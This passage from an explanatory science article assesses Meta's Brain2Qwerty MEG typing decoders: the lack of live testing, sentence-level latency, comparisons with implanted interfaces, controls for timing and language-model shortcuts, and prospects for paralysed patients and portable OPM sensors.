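Preparing the signal can also require data recorded after the moment being processed. The v1 team filtered the recordings with the default settings of MNE-Python, a software package for brain recordings. To remove slow drifts below 0.1 hertz, those settings in effect subtract an average that covers about 16 seconds on either side of each moment. A live system needs a filter that uses only past signal. Switching to one might have little effect on accuracy, but the decoder would have to be retrained on the newly filtered recordings. The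 public v2 code should show whether the newer system has the same problem.

### Decoding while the person types

The descriptions by Zhang and colleagues, Meta and The Decoder don't mention a live test, and the way the researchers trained the system makes one unlikely. The final model learned from all nine people, so they couldn't have finished it until the last volunteer had completed the training sessions. To test it live, they would have had to bring someone back, and nobody reports that they did.

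Decoding the same person live could give a different error rate even with the same model. The volunteers typed without seeing any text. If a live system displayed its output, their brains would respond to the letters, and the recordings would contain activity absent from the training data. Users might slow down or stop when a wrong word appeared. But they could also learn which ways of typing worked best, so the error rate might fall with practice.

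An earlier implant study shows how much offline processing can help. In 2021, a man with paralysed hands wrote by attempting handwriting movements. Lévy and colleagues give a character error rate of just under 6% for this system, and below 1% when a language model corrected the text offline. The brain signals were the same in both cases. A published offline error rate may therefore be several times lower than the error rate of the text the user saw on the screen.

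The v2 team could simulate live decoding without new recordings by replaying the stored ones in short pieces and withholding later data from the decoder. This would measure how accurate a live version would be and how long it would take to compute each word. It wouldn't show how people react to the output, which requires an online test.

### How long the wait would be

Neither Meta nor The Decoder gives the length of the v2 signal window, the hardware that runs the decoder or the delay before text appears. The minimum delay for a decoder that waits for the whole sentence is still easy to calculate:

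**Delay after a word** = time from the end of the word to the end of the sentence + computing time

Suppose someone types an eight-word sentence in eight seconds, one word per second, and the computer decodes it instantly. The first word appears only when the sentence ends, eight seconds after the person began typing it and seven seconds after they finished it. The last word appears as soon as it is finished, and the average delay after finishing a word is 3.5 seconds. A faster computer can't reduce any of these figures. If the system needs a one-second pause to recognise the end of the sentence, every word appears a second later.

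If a decoder waited for the space after each word and then needed another 0.3 seconds of signal, as in the v1 window, it would show each word about 0.3 seconds after that space.

Computing time is probably a minor problem. Qwen3-4B takes up about eight gigabytes at the usual precision, and a graphics processor has to read all of it for each word or part of a word the model generates. The v1 team used an Nvidia V100, an older processor that reads about 900 gigabytes a second. At that speed, each word or part takes about nine milliseconds, and a short sentence takes about a tenth of a second. Real software is slower, but even a second would be short compared with the wait for the sentence to end.

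The wait also grows when the user types slowly. The healthy v1 volunteers took 5.7 seconds on average to type a sentence. The faster implant user described below typed 110 characters a minute, and at that speed the 33 characters of "cars are not allowed on this road" would take 18 seconds. The slower user's top speed was 47 characters a minute, at which the same sentence would take 42 seconds. People with paralysis would probably wait much longer than the healthy volunteers for the same sentence.

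This matters more in conversation than in written messages. Someone writing an email or a text message sends complete sentences anyway, so a delay of a few seconds does little harm. In conversation, people usually answer within a fraction of a second, and someone else may start speaking during a long silence. Daniel Rubin, a neurologist who co-wrote the implant study, told Scientific American that "communication speed matters, because being part of a conversation matters."

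Errors make the delay worse, because the user sees them only when the sentence is complete. Brain2Qwerty v2 decoded 28% of the best volunteer's sentences perfectly. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, this volunteer would need an average of 3.6 attempts to get a perfect sentence, or about 29 seconds of typing for an eight-second sentence. The real average would probably be higher, since a sentence that fails once is likely to be difficult. If text appeared word by word, the user could stop at the first mistake and correct it.

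One solution would be to show a draft during typing and replace it at the end, as speech recognition on phones often does. The v2 encoder with v1's simple language model had a WER of 43%, only four points above the full system, so its text could serve as the draft until Qwen3 processes the complete sentence. This would work only if the encoder stayed nearly as accurate without later signal.

### A live test with implants

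Jude and colleagues have demonstrated live typing from brain activity with two participants, one with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement) and one with a spinal cord injury. Each participant had six small 64-electrode arrays in the motor cortex.

A QWERTY keyboard appears on a screen in front of the participant. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) explains that each letter corresponds to a finger and a direction (up, down or curled).

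According to the notes that Jude and colleagues published with their data, the decoder calculates the probability of every character 50 times a second, and the most likely key lights up in green. A language model that uses short sequences of characters updates the text continuously as the participant types, then produces a final version of the sentence. Participants could therefore see mistakes as they happened. In free typing, they wrote whatever they wanted, and decoding stopped when the system had detected no new characters for a while. To score the result, the researchers then asked participants what they had meant to write.

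The data include 120 of these freely typed sentences, 104 of them from one participant, and about 1,220 copied sentences. The notes are inconsistent about whether participants saw the decoded text while copying, but free typing was clearly live. The abstract doesn't specify which kind of sentence produced the published error rate.

The participant with the spinal cord injury reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with a word error rate of 1.6%. According to Nature Asia, that is 81% of the speed at which able-bodied people type on a smartphone, and the participant with ALS reached a top speed of 47 characters, or about nine words, a minute. The participant with ALS couldn't speak, and so had a greater need for the device than the faster participant, who could. The reports don't include a separate error rate for the slower participant.

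The healthy v2 volunteers probably typed faster than either of them, judging by v1. But they were using working fingers on a real keyboard, so their speed doesn't show how fast a paralysed person could type with MEG.

The implant needs calibration before each use. The minimum was 30 sentences, but on 12 of the 13 days when participants copied or freely typed sentences, they typed another 40 to 80 for calibration. Each participant had also made several hundred recordings of single finger movements, mostly on earlier days. The decoder may therefore have learned from more data than the 30 sentences, and the contrast with v2's 2,400 sentences per person is somewhat less extreme than it first appears. Even so, calibration takes minutes, whereas each v2 volunteer spent ten hours in the scanner.

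Both participants used the device where they lived. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes much more extensive use. A man with ALS used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job.

### How accurate implants are

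The Next Web reports 92% "sentence-level accuracy" for recent surgical work. The figure probably comes from a man with a speech implant, who labelled 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. A mostly correct sentence can still contain a wrong word, so the figure isn't comparable with the 28% of sentences that v2 decoded perfectly for its best volunteer. In formal tests, where the man attempted to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right.

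Other implants have been less accurate. The table combines those results with figures from a survey by Yang and colleagues:

| Implant | Words per minute | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, faster participant (2026) | 22 | 1.6% |
| Speech, long-term home user | 56 at home | Under 1% in formal tests |
| Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary (2024) | 32 | 2.5% |
| Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
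| Speech, locked-in participant, 50-word vocabulary (2026) | Not given | 22% |
| Same participant, unrestricted vocabulary | Not given | 48% in the best block |

The speech results can't be compared directly with Brain2Qwerty's, because attempted speech and typing involve different movements. They do show that electrodes inside the skull don't guarantee a low error rate. The 2023 implant was almost twice as fast as the 2024 one, but its WER was nearly ten times as high. The 2023 system's WER fell to 9.1% when its vocabulary was limited to 50 words.

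The last two rows come from another study led by Jude. Its participant was on a ventilator, had been unable to speak for a long time and was locked in, meaning almost completely paralysed. In the best live block without a restricted vocabulary, the implant got about half the words wrong, which is worse than v2's offline average of 39% for healthy typists. The difference between 39% and the typing implant's 1.6% therefore doesn't show how well either method would work for a locked-in person.

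## Whether the decoder reads the brain, and what that means for patients

A decoder can get words right without learning anything from the brain. It might use the rhythm of the typing, rely on a language model to predict likely English words, recognise sentences from its training data, or detect magnetic traces of muscle and head movement. Researchers can test for each shortcut with a control, an extra test that removes the brain activity or the suspected cue. The last column of the table is based on the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's announcement and press accounts of the paper.

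| Possible shortcut | Control | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Replace the MEG with a synthetic signal that keeps the timing | Outside researchers ran it, and accuracy collapsed | None reported |
| Language model guessing | Run the system without brain data, or with the recording of another sentence | None, but the EEG results help | Only a score for the encoder alone |
| Repeated sentences | Keep similar sentences out of training for every volunteer | Done | None reported |
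| Movement | Decode from eye, muscle and head-position measurements alone | Precautions, but no such test | None reported |

### Timing cues

The timing control comes from *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, by two Oxford researchers, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026). They studied a different decoder, built by d'Ascoli and colleagues, which identifies the words a person is hearing.

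That decoder takes three seconds of MEG from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together. Words follow one another so quickly that neighbouring windows share 91% of their signal on average. If the signal has a sharp peak one second into the first window and the next word starts 0.3 seconds later, the same peak appears 0.7 seconds into the second window. By comparing the windows, the network can infer how long the first word lasted, and a very short word is more likely to be "the" than "something".

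Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG signal with random pulses unrelated to the words, and cut the windows at the same moments as before. The decoder had to choose among 50 common words, so guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, all words in a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Real MEG, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal, overlapping windows | 22.0% |
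| Synthetic signal, no overlap | 5.8% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |

The network did almost as well with random pulses as with real brain recordings. The 9.5% for separate words suggests that MEG contains some information about them, but the network that was given whole sentences seems to have learned the easier cue instead. The result also held for 32 other listeners and in two other datasets.

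Brain2Qwerty v1 could have had the same fault. It also processed the windows of a sentence together, and its half-second windows overlapped whenever two keystrokes came less than half a second apart. But when Jayalath and Parker Jones ran their control on v1, its accuracy on test data fell from 34.9% with real MEG to 6.8% with the synthetic signal. Guessing would give 3.45%, because v1 had 29 kinds of character to choose from. (These figures give every character equal weight, so rare letters such as K and W, which v1 couldn't decode, pull them down.)

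The synthetic signal therefore reproduced only about a tenth of v1's advantage over guessing, but nearly all of the word decoder's. This makes sense because long words take longer to say than short ones, whereas pressing L takes about as long as pressing K. The tenth it did reproduce may come from habits such as pausing between words, or from a letter's position in the sentence, since many v1 sentences began with EL or LA.

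Jayalath and Parker Jones note that v2 doesn't assume aligned windows, so it can't work out keystroke times from the overlap between windows. They didn't run their control on v2, though, and the good result for v1 can't be assumed to hold for v2, which has a different encoder and a much more powerful language model. v2 probably still has one timing cue, the length of the recording. If the researchers cut each recording where the typing began and ended, its length gives a fair idea of the number of characters. The wrong sentence about falling down the stairs, decoded for the volunteer with the worst results, had 34 characters, and the target had 33. Length can't identify the words, but it narrows the choice for a language model. Training and testing v2 on synthetic signals as long as the real ones would show how much this helps.

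### Guessing and repetition

A language model can guess some words without any brain data. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured this with 100 short sentences that a patient might say to hospital staff. They assembled the sentences from MEG recordings of a healthy person hearing the individual words, and used Qwen3-8B, a larger model related to the one in v2. The model chose from 92 words and was given the number of words in each sentence.

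The language model alone had a word error rate (WER) of 73.8%, so it guessed about a quarter of the words correctly. The brain decoder alone did no better, at 74.3%, but the two together reached 36.6%. When the researchers shuffled the decoder's output so that each word was paired with the brain response to a different word, the WER rose to 88.3%. Random noise in place of the MEG gave 97.1%. The combination therefore worked only when the brain data belonged to the right words. Context still made a large difference. The WER on the same brain data was 55.2% when the prompt was generic instead of describing a patient talking to hospital staff.

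Guessing should be much harder with v2's sentences, which cover more than hospital requests. Even on a second, broader set of 100 patient sentences, the language model alone got 91.8% of the words wrong. The v2 encoder reached a WER of 55% with no language model at all, which is the best published evidence that the system uses the recordings. A language model that ignored them would also do about equally badly for all nine volunteers, but the best volunteer's WER was 22% and the average was 39%. It is less clear how much of the improvement from 55% to 39% comes from guesswork. Giving Qwen3 the right characters with word embeddings from another sentence would help answer that.

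For v1, the EEG results serve as a rough control. The EEG and MEG decoders used the same sentences and language model, yet the EEG decoder got about two-thirds of the characters wrong. If the language model could have guessed the sentences on its own, the poorer EEG signal wouldn't have mattered so much.

Lévy and colleagues also show what each part of v1 contributed. For the sentence EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS, the first network produced EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII. The second, which used the whole sentence, changed this to EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO. Much of the sentence was already recognisable at that point, and the language model then corrected the remaining errors.

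The v1 team kept similar sentences on the same side of the split between training and test data for all the volunteers, judging similarity with a score that gives more weight to rare words. The test used only about 13 of the 128 different sentences, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could have shifted the result. The v2 team had more varied material and could have used a much larger test set. Reporting the error rate separately for test sentences with and without a close match in the training data would show whether repetition inflated the score.

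### Traces of movement

Muscle activity, eye movements and shifts of the head can leave traces in an MEG recording. The synthetic-signal control replaces everything in the recording, so it shows that v1 used the recording but can't separate brain activity from these traces.

Suppose that pressing a key with the left hand tilts the head slightly one way, and pressing one with the right hand tilts it the other way. A decoder could then tell which hand pressed a key without using any brain activity. It would work for healthy typists but fail for a paralysed person, whose head wouldn't move in the same way.

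As precautions, the v1 team placed the keyboard 70 centimetres from the sensors, kept the volunteers' eyes on one spot with a rotating square, and used a 20-hertz filter to remove most muscle activity, which is strongest at higher frequencies. Slow head movements would still pass through that filter. The timing of the signal is more reassuring. In their companion paper, Zhang and colleagues could detect the first letter of a word from about 220 milliseconds before the keystroke, so the jolt of hitting the key can't explain that early signal. The finger may already be moving by then, though, so this isn't conclusive.

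A direct control would be to train a decoder on head position, eye tracking and forearm muscle activity, without the MEG data. The v2 team could run it if they recorded these measurements.

### Where the usable signal comes from

The Decoder reports that the signal in v2 comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, including that of the fingers. Dolan describes an earlier scalp-electrode study, led by Svetlana Pinet, that detected the motor regions for the left and right hands switching on and off in sequence as people typed.

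The mistakes in v1 also point to movement. The decoder tended to confuse letters that are close together on the keyboard, with a correlation of strength 0.73 between distance and confusion. Lévy and colleagues then had an algorithm sort the first network's internal representations of the keys into two groups, without telling it which hand typed which key. It separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys perfectly. When it sorted them into ten groups, the groups still followed the keyboard's layout.

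In the v1 study, Lévy and colleagues concluded from an analysis of typing errors that higher-level cognitive factors, as well as movement, play a part in the decoding. The first network's error rate was 52% on correctly typed characters and 71% on mistyped ones. It received only half a second of signal at a time, so the difference can't come from the rest of the sentence.

This evidence is weak, because the scoring probably used the intended key and so marked the network wrong when it output the key actually pressed. The network got 29% of mistyped characters right, which is more interesting because it may have detected the letter the volunteer had in mind. But people often hit a key next to the one they want, and v1 often confused neighbouring keys, so in some cases the network could have mistaken the pressed key for the intended one.

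The companion paper has better evidence. Before a volunteer typed a word, the brain activity carried information about the context first, then the word, its syllables and finally its letters. The traces of meaning were faint, and the correlation between predicted and actual embeddings peaked at 0.17 for words and 0.13 for context. The aligner in v2 may pick up some of this meaning, but it could also build its word embeddings entirely from letters.

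The same paper helps to explain how a decoder can separate fast typing into letters. The researchers could detect up to five successive letters in the brain activity at a single moment. Each letter was detectable for about 1.1 seconds, but its pattern kept changing, so a classifier trained at the moment of the keystroke worked for only about 280 milliseconds. Overlapping letters are at different stages, so their patterns differ.

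Testing v2 on random strings of letters would show how much it depends on language. If the encoder did nearly as well on "xq fmo trel" as on an English sentence, it would be relying mostly on finger movements.

### Why "mind reading" is misleading

Some headlines suggest that the system reads thoughts. Live Science ran *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* about v1, and Road to VR described v2 as a step closer to telepathy. The title *Text Without Typing* is misleading in another way, because the volunteers typed all 22,000 sentences.

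The decoder reconstructed keystrokes that cooperative volunteers were making on a real keyboard. The researchers chose the sentences, and the decoder used only the recordings from the typing phase. Neither version was tested on sentences that someone was only thinking. If a person in the scanner thought of a sentence without trying to type it, the motor cortex would probably produce very little signal for the encoder to use. Qwen3 might still write a fluent sentence, which could easily be mistaken for what the person was thinking.

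Using the decoder on someone secretly would also be difficult, because the person has to keep their head still inside a large helmet in a shielded room. Privacy could become a more serious concern if researchers learn to decode silent speech. Jayalath and Parker Jones argue that practical systems should decode only signals that users provide deliberately and with informed consent.

Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin who wasn't involved in the research, commented on v1 before it was peer reviewed. He told Live Science that the team was doing "as much as we can do with current technology" with these signals. In that remark, he praised the method highly but didn't claim that the system reads thoughts.

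### From healthy typists to patients

Meta presents the research as a way to help millions of people whose brain lesions prevent them from communicating. The Next Web objects that the system learns from typing, "the one thing its intended users cannot do". Lévy and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limitation in v1, which they thought might suit people with degenerative diseases who can still move, but not people who are locked in. They suggested asking patients to imagine typing, or building a decoder that works for new people without being trained on their data.

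Brain2Qwerty v2 removes part of this difficulty, because training requires only a recording and the matching sentence. A paralysed person could hear "cars are not allowed on this road" and attempt to type it, and the researchers would already know the correct text.

Attempted movement can produce a usable signal, since it drives the implanted typing system of Jude and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' survey lists other examples. In one, a system using electrodes on the surface of a person's brain identified which of ten gestures they were imagining with 66% accuracy. In another, a speech implant had a word error rate of 24.7% when its user attempted to speak without using their voice, compared with 23.8% overall.

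None of these results show that MEG, which records from much farther away, could detect attempted typing. Healthy typists also feel their fingers move and touch the keys. In v1, the signal that distinguished left-hand from right-hand keystrokes was clearest 40 milliseconds after the key press, late enough for sensations from the finger to have reached the brain. Someone who cannot move or feel their hands would not produce the signal from these sensations. Retraining v1 on windows that end before the key press would give a rough idea of how much the decoder depends on that signal.

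Both Brain2Qwerty studies tested only healthy people making real movements, so they provide no direct evidence about patients. Results for imagined movement with EEG are not very encouraging. Lévy and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a decoder distinguished four kinds of imagined movement with 43.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. MEG has a clearer signal than EEG, but typing requires many more than four keys.

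The hospital sentences that Jayalath and Parker Jones tested are closer to what a patient might want to say, but the recordings came from a healthy listener and the decoder knew when each word began. The WER of 36.6% also required five recordings of every word, and it rose to 65.6% with only one. Repetition might help patients too, since a decoder could combine several attempts at the same sentence, but five attempts would take five times as long.

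Pooling many people's recordings to train the decoder helped the healthy volunteers in v2, so it might also reduce the hours of recording each patient has to provide. But all nine volunteers could move their fingers. If attempted typing produces a different pattern of brain activity from actual typing, their data will be less useful to someone who is paralysed.

Patients also have alternatives that don't require surgery. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) notes that people with paralysis commonly use eye-gaze tracking to communicate. An eye tracker needs no shielded room, so to be a better option, an MEG system would have to be faster, less tiring or usable by people who can't control their eyes.

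### Getting out of the shielded room

The v2 researchers hope that portable sensors called optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) will bring the system into clinics. Lévy and colleagues also suggested OPMs for v1. An OPM shines a laser through a small glass cell containing a vapour of atoms. A magnetic field changes the atoms' behaviour, which changes how much light passes through the cell to a detector.

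Sitting directly on the scalp brings an OPM closer to the brain than a superconducting sensor. The magnetic field from a patch of cortex weakens roughly with the square of the distance. At three centimetres, it would be almost three times as strong as at five:

(5 / 3)² ≈ 2.8

OPMs have more internal noise than superconducting sensors, so a stronger field doesn't guarantee better decoding. But they can move with the head, which would make long sessions easier for patients who can't sit still.

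Road to VR cites the OPMs made by the company Cerca as an example of equipment much smaller than a conventional scanner. The Brain2Qwerty results don't show that typing can be decoded with them.

The larger obstacle is magnetic shielding, which OPM systems still need, as Road to VR points out. Many OPMs work only in fields of a few nanotesla, around ten thousand times weaker than the Earth's. Even in a shielded room, a sensor that moves through the remaining field records a changing signal. Head movements are slow, so much of this interference falls below 20 hertz, the range v1 used to decode typing. Coils around the patient can cancel some of the remaining field, but they add equipment.

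A patient would therefore probably have to use an OPM decoder in a hospital or research centre, at least at first. That wouldn't much help someone who wants to chat at home, but it might be enough for diagnosis. Lévy and colleagues mention patients who respond poorly or not at all, some of whom may be conscious. A single reliable answer from such a person could affect their care, even if it took an hour in a scanner. The decoder would need to signal when it found no message, because an unresponsive patient couldn't correct a sentence that the language model made up.
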